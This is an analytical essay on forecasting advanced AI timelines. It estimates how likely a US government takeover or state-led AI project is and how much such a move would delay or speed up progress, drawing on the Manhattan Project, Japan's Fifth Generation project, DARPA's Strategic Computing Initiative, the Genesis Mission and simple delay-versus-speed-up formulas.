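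### What a forecaster could still observe

If the work became secret, the last public measurements would quickly go out of date. The length of task that a model can manage has recently been growing about tenfold a year. If the pace of development halved after the takeover, task length would grow about threefold in a year, and if the pace doubled, it would grow about a hundredfold. After a year without data, a forecaster would have to allow for a thirtyfold range.

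Chips would be the best remaining evidence. Nvidia and the memory manufacturers report their sales to investors, and a government that took a large part of their output would leave other customers short. If it instead pooled chips companies already had, those companies' paying users would notice slower service or higher prices. These signs would give a fair idea of how much compute the project had, but not of how it used that compute or how good its methods were.

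A project that built new data centres would also need a lot of power. The national project Berg and Ho imagined would draw roughly 18 to 24 gigawatts, which nobody could hide from utilities or satellites. The largest sites take up to two years to build, so observers would have some warning. But a project that took over existing data centres might make no changes visible to satellites, and Epoch AI's list of sites covers less than half of the world's AI compute.

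Hiring would be a less useful sign of a secret AI project than the Manhattan Project suggests. Wellerstein found that the Manhattan Project made about 610,000 hires, nearly five times its peak workforce, because so many workers left and needed replacing. Most of those hired built or ran plants, and Los Alamos had only a couple of thousand people. An AI project's core team might be only a few hundred people, mostly already employed by the companies, so a better sign would be well-known researchers leaving public view at about the same time. Small details can also reveal a move. Princeton's physicists avoided buying tickets to Albuquerque at the local station, except for Feynman, who bought his there because he assumed everyone else would go elsewhere. The clerk immediately guessed that the crates the university had been sending to Albuquerque for weeks were for him.

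A halt in publication can reveal secret research. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through American journals for responses to his work on fission and found that the leading researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

How much a forecaster should infer from silence depends on how common it would be without a secret project:

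odds after = odds before × P(silence if there is a project) / P(silence if there isn't)

A halt in publishing is stronger evidence of a secret project when researchers normally publish their work. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a secret project exists at 10 percent, and expects silence 80 percent of the time if one does. If researchers would fall silent 20 percent of the time without a project, silence raises the chance to about 31 percent. If they would fall silent 60 percent of the time without one, it raises the chance to only about 13 percent. Physicists in 1940 published almost everything, so Flyorov could learn a lot from a gap in the journals. AI companies already withhold most of their methods, so a few missing papers would mean very little.

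A halt in new products would be more revealing, because companies need to sell their models to pay for chips. If several companies stopped releasing better models while chip deliveries continued, a state project would be one plausible explanation. Another is that the companies had agreed to hold back models they considered unsafe, and outsiders might be unable to tell the two apart for months.

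## State AI programmes so far, and the time a takeover would cost

Japan and the United States each ran a large programme to speed up AI in the 1980s, and the United States began another in November 2025. None has produced a leading general AI model, but they give some idea of how states choose goals and methods in AI, and how long states take to get started.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

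In 1982 Japan's trade and industry ministry began a ten-year project to build what it called fifth-generation computers. It set up a research institute in Tokyo, ICOT, under the engineer Kazuhiro Fuchi, and computer makers such as Fujitsu and Hitachi lent the institute young researchers. The ministry spent about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million.

Fuchi bet on logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer infers what follows from them, step by step. The planners wanted a machine with many processors that could make between 100 million and a billion of these logical inferences a second, about a thousand times as many as the better machines of the time. They also hoped for computers that could hold a conversation and translate between languages with 90 percent accuracy, but soon scaled these aims back.

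By 1992, ICOT had roughly reached the low end of its target range for inferences per second. But hardly anyone wanted the machines, because ordinary workstations had improved so quickly that special hardware for logic no longer offered much advantage. The software needed that hardware, and the ministry eventually offered the software for free. Faster inference also did little to give Japan the AI it wanted for conversation and translation, since nobody could write down all the rules these require.

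It had also committed to one method for ten years, whereas Groves funded several routes to the bomb. Neural networks had little place in the plan, though they eventually did learn to translate.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The Fifth Generation project alarmed the Americans, and DARPA used it to persuade Congress to pay for the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA spent about $1 billion on the initiative between 1983 and 1993. It chose three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. The planners expected these to create demand for better vision, speech and reasoning software, which would need faster computers and chips, and all of these had to improve together.

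The vehicle fell well short of the goal. In May 1985 it followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace. By 1987 it could reach about 20 kilometres an hour, but shadows still caused it to make errors and it was far from useful to the Army. DARPA ended the vehicle project in the late 1980s. No self-driving car finished the agency's desert race until 2005, when computers were vastly faster and sensors much better.

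Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who wrote the standard history of the initiative, found that its parts were never integrated as planned. Successive managers had different priorities. A new head of DARPA's computing office cut AI funding sharply in 1987 because he doubted the methods would work. Most of the later money went to parallel computers. The initiative helped produce useful research on these and on speech recognition, but not the machine intelligence DARPA had described to Congress.

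Private investors made much the same mistake as governments. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and Symbolics, the best-known maker, filed for bankruptcy in 1993. The government programmes therefore failed more because of the state of the field in the 1980s than because governments ran them. This fits Levin and Maas's argument that funding can't achieve much until researchers know how to divide up the problem.

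Neither Strategic Computing nor Japan's project was a crash programme. Strategic Computing cost about $100 million a year, or 0.002 percent of American GDP, which was then around $5 trillion. The Manhattan Project's share was about 200 times larger. Japan spent a similarly tiny share of its GDP on its own project. The two projects are decent evidence that a government can choose the wrong method and keep to it for years, but we can't infer much from them about what a government could do with a wartime budget.

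### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with *Executive Order 14363* (2025), which called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order describes a mission to apply AI to scientific discovery, rather than a race to AGI. The Department of Energy, which runs the mission, has to connect government supercomputers, datasets and laboratories in a single platform and provide "domain-specific foundation models", meaning models trained for particular sciences.

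Genesis researchers therefore mostly use other organisations' models, and the programme is not an attempt to build a frontier model. According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), research teams get access to advanced AI models and software from industry partners. CDO Magazine reports that they reach frontier models through a "Model Access Gateway" on the platform. The closest to an exception is the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which the department began in August 2026. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the department was asking researchers and companies for ideas. The initiative could eventually produce a general model, but it is far from a project to overtake Anthropic or OpenAI.

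The department also depends on companies for chips. In October 2025, a month before the order, it announced plans for a supercomputer called Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, or about one percent of the 27 million in Berg and Ho's hypothetical national project.

#### Deadlines

The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to send the White House a list of at least 20 scientific challenges, and the president's science adviser another 30 days to expand it. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the department published 26 challenges on 12 February 2026. That was day 80, within the 90 days allowed.

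The deadlines at 90, 120 and 240 days were for an inventory of computing resources, a plan for data and a review of robotic laboratories. These are mostly internal paperwork, and outsiders can't easily judge their quality. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, said that teams were on track to meet the remaining deadlines, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026).

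The most demanding deadline was day 270, 21 August 2026, by which the secretary had to "seek to demonstrate" that the platform could work on at least one challenge. Two months earlier, the department's nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, had announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that engineers designed with the help of AI and partly 3D-printed. The agency called it the first tangible demonstration of the platform (NNSA, 2026). The vehicle probably satisfies the order, which required only an attempt.

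The department showed an early version of the platform in July. One of its main features was a single sign-on, which lets people from different institutions log in with their existing accounts. An Oak Ridge manager told FedScoop that her team had spent several months on this and that the problem was administrative as well as technical. A merged AI project would have the same problem on a larger scale, because it would have to connect companies that have spent years trying to keep each other out of their systems.

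#### Money and projects

*Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that within three weeks of the order, the department announced $320 million for AI-for-science projects, largely at national laboratories. It could move that fast because the laboratories already worked for it. An open competition took longer. It drew more than 5,000 proposals, a department record according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), and the department selected 278 of them on 22 July, eight months after the order. Universities lead 168 of these, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build nuclear plants faster.

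In October the Department of Energy added 12 larger awards worth $159 million and six smaller ones. This brought the first-year total to 297, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The new projects include a computer model of a fusion device, tools for designing enzymes and software to run particle accelerators. They may well produce good science, but a few hundred teams working on separate problems are closer to a research council's portfolio than to Los Alamos.

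Other money comes from partners. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, much of it as computing time and access to models. Even if all $7.5 billion were cash for a single year, it would equal only about three days of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft combined, at their rate in the third quarter of 2026.

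Congress has been less generous than the partners. Both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027. A Senate draft in November recommended at most about $468 million for Genesis-related work across three offices. Wilkinson reports that nearly two months into the fiscal year, Congress still hadn't passed the budget, so the department was running on the previous year's funding levels.

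After one year, Gil said the mission was making good progress but had too little money to have the effect it should. He called it a "decade-long endeavor" that could not succeed on the intended scale unless Congress adopted it, and he wants a law to make it permanent. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, notes that Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis. Gil has an obvious interest in asking for more money, but the budget figures support his claim that the mission is underfunded.

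Comparing Genesis with the Manhattan Project is misleading about its size but useful for understanding timing. A president can start a programme in a day and get existing laboratories moving in weeks, but he can't make Congress fund it. The phrase "subject to available appropriations" appears throughout the order.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Five days later he announced the government's newest AI body, the "Super Intelligence Force". It is in effect a task force on AI, a smaller change than its name suggests.

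Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump told it to coordinate federal work so that the United States stays ahead in AI, and to talk to consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump had not said what powers the group would have.

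Like the Uranium Committee when it began, Clayton's coordinating group is small and has little authority. It can't tell a company when to start or stop a training run, and Trump did not give it a model to build. The week before, he had announced that AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, which makes a takeover seem less likely. But the group brings together intelligence, defence and personnel officials and gives them direct access to the president. A state-led project would need all of them, so the group might save a few weeks of organising if the government later decided to start one.

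### China's chip machines and its AI companies

China has a state-led project much closer to the Manhattan model, but it is for making chips. Making the best AI chips requires machines that print very fine patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and under American pressure the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year, with help from former ASML engineers. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state research institutes on the project, and some staff reportedly work under false names.

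China's prototype produced EUV light but had not made working chips. According to Reuters, the government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips. If China takes three to five years, that will be impressive for a state project. But its engineers already know that such a machine can work, some of them have helped to build one, and they can take apart older ASML equipment. Even once the machine can make a few working chips, China will still be some way from producing millions of them cheaply in a factory.

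The Chinese government has relied much more on companies to develop AI models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, is a start-up. The state helps with subsidies, cheap power and public research, and it can put pressure on any of the companies, but it does not direct their training runs the way it directs work on EUV lithography.

A state-backed Chinese laboratory was ahead for a time. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city and the science ministry had helped to found, announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. That was ten times as many as GPT-3 had, although Wu Dao 2.0 used only some of them for each word. It attracted a lot of attention but few users, and companies later took the lead. Tang Jie, the professor who led the work, had also co-founded Zhipu AI, a company that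 became one of China's main model developers. This is only one case, but it suggests that people in a state laboratory may prefer to develop their ideas in a company, even in China.

The Chinese government's choice seems sensible. It directs work that has a clear goal, that foreigners have shown to be possible, and that no company could easily fund alone. It leaves the development of AI models to competing firms.

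### What a takeover would have to get done

The switching delay is the time lost while work moves from companies to a state-led project. It isn't the same as the time the move takes. If Congress debates a bill for a year and the companies carry on as usual, AI loses nothing. If half the researchers then spend six months waiting for permission to work, it loses about three months. In general,

time lost = duration of the disruption × share of the normal pace lost

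and the losses from separate periods add up. Historical cases can supply the durations. The shares are mostly guesswork.

A president with legal authority for a takeover can act almost at once. Woodrow Wilson announced on 26 December 1917 that the government would take over the railways, and it had control two days later, under a law Congress had passed in 1916. Most of the managers stayed in their jobs, and Congress settled the compensation afterwards. Acting without such a law is riskier. Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks. An AI company could also go to court, which would leave the project's future uncertain until the courts ruled.

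New legislation takes longer. Civilian control of atomic energy took about a year to establish. Senator Brien McMahon introduced the bill in December 1945, Truman signed it in August 1946, and the new commission took over in January 1947. Outright nationalisation would also require compensation. Investors valued OpenAI alone at $500 billion in October 2025, an amount that a project with the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would take nearly four years to spend. A contract with the existing companies avoids most of this delay and expense, which is one reason to expect a government to prefer it.

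**Appropriations.** Congress can be quick in an emergency. Trump signed the first Covid package, worth $8.3 billion, 11 days after the White House asked for money. The CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, is a better guide to ordinary times. President Biden signed it in August 2022, and the Commerce Department finalised the first factory award 25 months later, in September 2024. Much of that time went on applications and negotiations. Many companies started building before they had the money, so the delay to the factories was smaller. AI companies could likewise keep paying for their own work for a while, as long as they trusted the government to pay them back.

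**Security clearances.** In early 2025 the government took about eight months to process a typical new top-secret clearance, though it can issue interim clearances sooner. But only citizens can get ordinary clearances, and many AI researchers are foreign. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but a strict rule could still permanently exclude a large part of the best staff, which would be worse than an eight-month wait.

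The bomb project let many people start work before their clearance or legal status was settled. Oppenheimer had been running Los Alamos for months before Groves forced his clearance through in July 1943. Fermi was legally an enemy alien for most of 1942, while he was working towards the first chain reaction. A government in enough of a hurry could make similar exceptions for an AI project, but it would be most nervous about Chinese-born people, and keeping secrets from China would be one of the project's main purposes.

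**Pay and resignations.** Most federal salaries stop a little below $200,000 a year, a small fraction of what a senior researcher at an AI company earns. Contractors can pay more, as those that run Los Alamos and the other national laboratories do. Keeping staff who object to a takeover may be harder than matching their pay. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened within days to follow him to Microsoft. Researchers in a nationwide merger might not have another rich employer to join, but the episode shows how quickly a laboratory could lose its staff if they disliked a new owner. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it.

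NASA's early history suggests that changing a contract is much easier than moving people. The agency opened in October 1958 and took over the Jet Propulsion Laboratory from the Army about two months later. The California Institute of Technology continued to run the laboratory, and the engineers stayed where they were. NASA also wanted the Army's rocket team under Wernher von Braun, but that transfer didn't happen until July 1960, 21 months after NASA opened, mostly because the Army resisted it.

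Groves approved Los Alamos as a site in November 1942, and scientists began arriving in March 1943, before construction was finished. Compton had gathered the main chain-reaction groups in Chicago even faster, between January and the spring of 1942. An AI project's researchers could probably move to a secure site as quickly, since they need offices and good network connections more than heavy equipment.

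The data centres are harder. In April 2025 the Department of Energy asked companies about building AI data centres on its land, and aimed to have them running by the end of 2027, two years and eight months later. Private builders have been much faster. A state project would presumably start with the companies' existing data centres and try to secure them in place, but the research organisation RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to protect a frontier model against the most capable states. If officials insisted on that standard before letting work resume, it might be delayed for years. More likely, they would accept weaker protection and improve it while work continued.

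| Component | At an ordinary pace | Fast precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | About 12 months (atomic energy law and handover) | 2 days (railways, 1917) |
| Money | 25 months from law to first final award (CHIPS Act) | 11 days from request to law (Covid, 2020) |
| Clearances | About 8 months (top secret, 2025) | Work before clearance (bomb project) |
| Moving staff | 21 months (von Braun's team) | About 3 months (Chicago, 1942) |
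| Secure site | 2 years 8 months (planned federal data centres) | About 4 months (Los Alamos) |

### Adding up the delay

Adding up the ordinary durations in the table, which total more than eight years, would overstate the delay, because most of the tasks can go on at the same time and most leave the companies free to work in the meantime. The fast precedents are not a reliable substitute, because nearly all come from a war or a pandemic, when hardly anyone objected.

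If a government acted in a crisis, signed contracts with the companies and left their staff in place, negotiations and reorganisation might halve the pace of work for three months. Clearances and new security rules might then keep it a quarter below normal for another eight months. The total loss would be 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 months. It could be smaller if the government improvised as Groves did or let people work on interim clearances. Operation Warp Speed was supporting large vaccine trials within about ten weeks of its launch, but it barely disturbed the companies' own teams.

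Suppose the government acts without a crisis, merges the companies at a new site and requires full clearance for anyone working on the main models. The pace might fall by half during six months of legal and organisational argument, by half during another eight months of vetting, and by a fifth for six more months while teams learn to work together. The total delay would be 3 + 4 + 1.2 months, or about eight months. Large-scale resignations, a lost court case or a strict rule on foreign staff could easily push it past a year.

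AI itself could shorten the delay. Software agents don't need a salary or a background check, so if they did most of the research, work could continue with fewer people. But government systems need approval to handle secret data. This commonly takes months, and officials might be especially wary of allowing agents on a classified network.

The companies might also slow down before the government acts. A firm that expects the state to take its data centres has little reason to order more chips, at least until it knows what the state will pay. If Congress debated the takeover for a year and companies cut their expansion in the meantime, the project would start with fewer chips than it would otherwise have had. A government could prevent much of this by promising early to pay for whatever the companies had already ordered.

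## How the record changes a forecast for advanced AI

A government takeover might delay advanced AI by a few months to more than a year, though pooling chips might make up some of that time. A forecaster who has already estimated when companies will build advanced AI therefore also has to estimate how likely a takeover is and how much it would change that date. People have put much more work into estimating the likelihood of a takeover than its effect on the date.

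### How likely is a state-led project?

The most careful estimate is still the 34 percent from Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, held online in 2025. The 11 participants made forecasts alone, then saw each other's reasoning and a set of historical cases, discussed them, and gave final figures. The professional forecasters averaged 28 percent and the policy experts 40 percent.

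The question didn't count a government acquiring a finished model, so seizing AIR-10 the day after a company built it wouldn't qualify, although three participants thought the government was more likely to step in at that point. Excluding such cases is right for a forecast of dates, because taking a finished system doesn't change when that system arrived.

The historical cases were 35 American innovations in five reference classes.

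| Reference class | State-led share | Why AI might belong in it |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | It will affect most industries |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% | It is hard to build and the pay-off is uncertain |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% | It has beneficial and harmful uses |
| Megaprojects (over 0.1% of GDP) | 78% | It may be extremely expensive |
| Past AI developments | 23% | It continues the same line of work |

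The plain average of these shares is 52 percent. The participants also used an interactive tool that ran a regression to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that a government leads, then used those estimates to predict the outcome for a new technology. With all five classes weighted equally, the tool gave 59 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 21 to 88 percent.

Weighting the classes equally is hard to defend. Governments probably led most megaprojects because few companies could pay for them, and companies are already paying for AI. Past AI work seems the closest match, and it has the lowest share. Giving it half the weight in a plain average, and splitting the rest evenly among the other classes, lowers the result from 52 percent to about 41 percent.

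Eight of the 11 participants raised their forecasts because of the historical data, most of them only slightly. Their first forecasts closely predicted their final ones (R² = 0.9). The average 90 percent interval was about 50 percentage points wide at the end, slightly wider than at the start. The group was no surer after three hours of evidence and argument, so the 34 percent forecast should carry little more weight than a well-informed guess.

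An exploratory calculation from 2024 gives a lower starting point of 28 percent. By its count, the US government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 important innovations since the 1880s, with shared control counted as a fraction. Control meant making at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. The share was 35 percent in war or cold war and 19 percent in peacetime. It was also higher for expensive projects (38 percent) than for cheaper ones (24 percent).

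These gaps rest on very few cases. The percentages imply only about 12 peacetime innovations, so roughly two of them account for the difference between war and peace. The gaps also depend on how each innovation is classified. The aeroplane counts as private because the Wright brothers had no government affiliation, but someone who dated the technology from the mass production of military aircraft would classify it differently.

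The 2024 calculation and the workshop drew on the same researcher's case data, so a forecaster shouldn't treat them as independent. Both measure who led the work, not how fast it went. The atomic bomb would count as one state-led success whether it had taken three years or thirty. The list also includes only innovations that somebody achieved, so it omits every state project that failed. A high state-led share could mean that governments are quick, or only that nobody else tried.

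Newer forecasts are mostly lower. On Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions, the chance that the first AGI comes from a government project stood at 11 percent in mid-2026, compared with 87 percent for a for-profit corporation. The forecast on a similar question about "transformative AI" was 13 percent in 2025, according to Anderson-Samways and Delaney. Part of the gap may come from differing definitions. Metaculus forecasters might not count a group of companies under government direction as a government project, whereas consortia and private contractors account for 23 of the workshop's 34 percentage points.

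Forecasts of government control in general are higher. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) gave a 20 percent chance that the government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029. Octagon AI, a site that tracks prediction markets, listed a price of 40 percent in mid-2026 for a similar event before 2030. The second figure is weak evidence, since the site's commentary looks automated and the market's rules may count fairly loose forms of control. Neither event has to involve the company closest to AGI.

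There seems to be about a 20 percent chance that a state-led project will build the first AGI in the United States by 2035, with a plausible range of 10 to 34 percent. The probability should depend heavily on when AGI arrives. Four workshop participants argued that AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government had a plan. The chance is probably below 10 percent if AGI arrives in 2027, whereas arrival in 2035 would leave time for two more presidential elections and many more opportunities for a crisis.

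### When a takeover would save time

Suppose that the companies would need another R months to reach some milestone if they carried on. A takeover stops the work for s months, the switching delay, and after that the work goes m times as fast, where m is the pace multiplier. The time to the milestone becomes

T = s + R/m

and the takeover brings the date forward only if

s < R(1 − 1/m)

A project with three times the leading company's compute would have an m of 1.5 if extra chips could speed up only half of the work. If the company were two years from finishing, the work would take the project 16 months after the switch, so the takeover would save time if the delay were under eight months. If the company were six months from finishing, the work would take four months, and the delay would have to be under two. The table gives the break-even delay in months for other values.

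| Time remaining | m = 1.25 | m = 1.5 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 months | 2.4 | 4 | 6 |
| 24 months | 4.8 | 8 | 12 |
| 60 months | 12 | 20 | 30 |

The multiplier m has to include anything that slows the work as well as the gain from chips. If chips make the work 1.5 times as fast, but secrecy and the loss of competition each cut the pace by 15 percent, m is 1.5 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 1.08. With two years of work remaining, a takeover would then save time only if the switch caused a delay of less than two months. If m is below 1, a takeover cannot save time even if the switch causes no delay.

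The formula also treats the delay as a complete stop, whereas a real takeover would probably slow the work over a longer period. The losses estimated from past takeovers and reorganisations, 3.5 months in a crisis and about eight months otherwise, came from disruptions of 11 and 20 months. If the faster pace begins only when the disruption ends, the project also misses the speed-up on the work it does during the disruption. In the crisis case, the staff would do 7.5 months' worth of work in 11 months. At 1.5 times the pace, that work would have taken five months, so the effective delay is 11 − 5 = 6 months. For the 20-month disruption, the same calculation gives an effective delay of about 12 months.

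With those delays and an m of 1.5, a crisis takeover has to begin at least 18 months before the companies would have finished just to match them, and a slower, more contentious one has to begin about three years before. A government could shorten these lead times by pooling the chips on the first day and sorting out the organisation afterwards.

### Why a late takeover gains so little

When a government takeover raises a project's pace, the time saved is proportional to the work left, but the delay the takeover causes doesn't shrink in the same way. Vetting a thousand researchers takes about as long in a project's last year as in its first. A government that waits for proof that AGI is close will therefore tend to take over too late to speed up the project.

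On some forecasts, that point has already passed. Lifland and colleagues' November 2026 forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. One of their simple extrapolations gave September 2027. If that is right, about nine months remained at the start of December 2026, and the break-even delay at an m of 1.5 is three months. This is shorter than even the optimistic estimate of 3.5 months, which doesn't allow for the faster pace starting late. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

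Interrupting research after AI has transformed it means losing much more progress. Once AIR-10 is running, a month of complete standstill loses as much algorithmic research as ten months would have produced at the old pace. Several workshop participants thought the government might care more about later systems, perhaps ones closer to superintelligence, than about AIR-10 itself. A takeover at that stage could still make sense for security or to control how the government and others use the system, but it could save little time.

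### When the multiplier changes

The formula doesn't require the companies' pace to be constant. Suppose progress speeds up because better AI does more of the research, and the state project is always m times as fast as the companies would be with equally capable AI. The remaining time is still exactly R/m, where R already includes the companies' acceleration. This acceleration seems substantial, since Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's findings that AI now speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7.

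Acceleration from a growing supply of chips works differently, because factories keep producing chips while researchers wait for their passes. Suppose that this growth alone doubles the pace every year and that the companies would finish in two years. A project that starts without delay and is always 1.5 times as fast as the companies would be on the same date finishes in 19 months, so it saves five months instead of eight. But a delay at the start also sets the project back less, because the pace is slowest then. The project could stand still for the first year and still finish when the companies would have, as long as somebody kept buying the chips.

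Progress depends on both better AI and more chips, so the real case presumably lies somewhere between these examples. Early interruptions delay progress by their full length to the extent that AI's own contribution drives it, and by less than the formula implies to the extent that chips do.

The multiplier could also change. The advantage from pooling would shrink if investors withdrew and Congress didn't replace their money. If m were 1.5 for the first year and 1 after that, two years of work would take 18 months plus the delay. But m could rise as AI took over tasks that now have to wait for people, because extra chips would then speed up more of the work.

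Turning away customers to free up compute would speed up AI research only modestly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative example, not a measurement, of a company that uses 64 percent of its compute for research to make models more capable and 19 percent to serve customers. A government that moved all the customers' share to this research would have at most 1.3 times as much compute for it. If extra chips can speed up only half of the work, the whole effort would be about 13 percent faster.

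Larsen and Dean's proposal also provides a rough check on the value of m. They estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. If the explosion would otherwise come about a year after the limit began, cutting research compute to roughly a quarter halves the pace. By the same relation, a project with three times the compute would be about 1.7 times as fast. This is close enough to 1.5 that the figure seems sensible for the effect of chips alone, though the check depends on one group's model.

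Security rules might reduce the pace more gradually. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that a limit on research compute slows progress immediately, while making researchers use older models has more of its effect in the long term. A classified project could unintentionally restrict its own researchers to older models if officials had to approve each new one for internal use. In the AI Futures Project's model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). A two-month approval process could therefore delay superintelligence by about four months, which is more than the basic estimate for an entire crisis takeover.

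### Low, middle and high cases

The following cases are illustrations of how the numbers combine, and not predictions. All of them suppose that a possible takeover comes when the companies are on average 24 months from the milestone. If p is the chance of a takeover, the average date moves by

p × (s + R/m − R)

In the low case, the government takes over slowly and loses more through secrecy and poor management than it gains from chips. In the middle case, it acts in a crisis and speeds up the work modestly. In the high case, it pools the chips almost at once, keeps the staff, and can use more compute on three-quarters of the work. The table gives times in months, and a plus sign means a later date. The last column assumes that the companies' own finishing date has a standard deviation of 12 months.

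| Case | Delay s | Multiplier m | Time to milestone after takeover | Shift in average at p = 20% | Shift in average at p = 34% | Standard deviation at p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover | None | 1 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Low | 12 | 0.8 | 42 | +3.6 | +6.1 | 14.6 |
| Middle | 6 | 1.25 | 25.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 | 11.6 |
| High | 4 | 2 | 16 | −1.6 | −2.7 | 11.5 |

A forecaster who gives a takeover a 20 percent chance should bring the average date forward by only about seven weeks, even in the high case. The low case shifts the average more because a project can save at most the time remaining, but its delay has no upper limit. At a 10 percent chance, the shifts are half as large.

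The spread narrows slightly in the middle and high cases because a faster pace also shrinks the uncertainty about how much work remains. But a forecaster doesn't know which case would apply. If all three are equally likely, the average time after a takeover is 27.7 months and the standard deviation is about 15.3, compared with 12 for the companies. The overall spread comes from

SD² = (1 − p)σ₀² + pσ₁² + p(1 − p)d²

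where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations without and with a takeover, and d is the difference between the two averages. With p at 20 percent, the average date moves back by about three weeks and the standard deviation rises from 12 months to 12.8. At 34 percent, the average moves back by about five and a half weeks and the standard deviation rises to 13.3. Most of the extra uncertainty is on the late side.

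The chance of a takeover almost certainly depends on how long AGI takes, but these figures treat it as constant. Suppose the companies are equally likely to need nine months or 60 months to reach AGI, and that the government takes over in 5 percent of the short futures and 35 percent of the long ones. With the middle case's delay and multiplier, a takeover postpones AGI by 4.2 months in the short future and brings it forward by six months in the long one, so the average date comes forward by about a month. If the chance of a takeover were 20 percent in both futures, the average date would come forward by less than a week. Governments are more likely to have time to act when AGI is further off, which is also when a takeover can speed it up, so a takeover should affect the later part of a forecast much more than the next year or so.

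The government's motive for taking over also affects the forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls for legislation that includes speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without people. He opposes a pause, while the AI Futures Project wants one as soon as possible. A government that took over because it shared these worries might deliberately choose an m well below 0.8. This would change the forecast date, even though it would not reflect how competently the government ran the project.

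Forecasters' ordinary revisions are much larger than most of these shifts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. An adjustment of three weeks for a possible government takeover is small by comparison. A forecaster who wants a better date should therefore spend more effort on estimating R than on refining p, at least until there are signs that a government is preparing to act.

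### Why a six-week training delay costs only a few days

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) describes a real interruption on a smaller scale. It quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the text-prediction stage, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

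The 42-day delay probably postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities only slightly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median postponement of two to three days from the AI Futures Project's model, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. That is about 6 percent of the delay, equivalent to all of Anthropic's research going 6 percent slower for six weeks.

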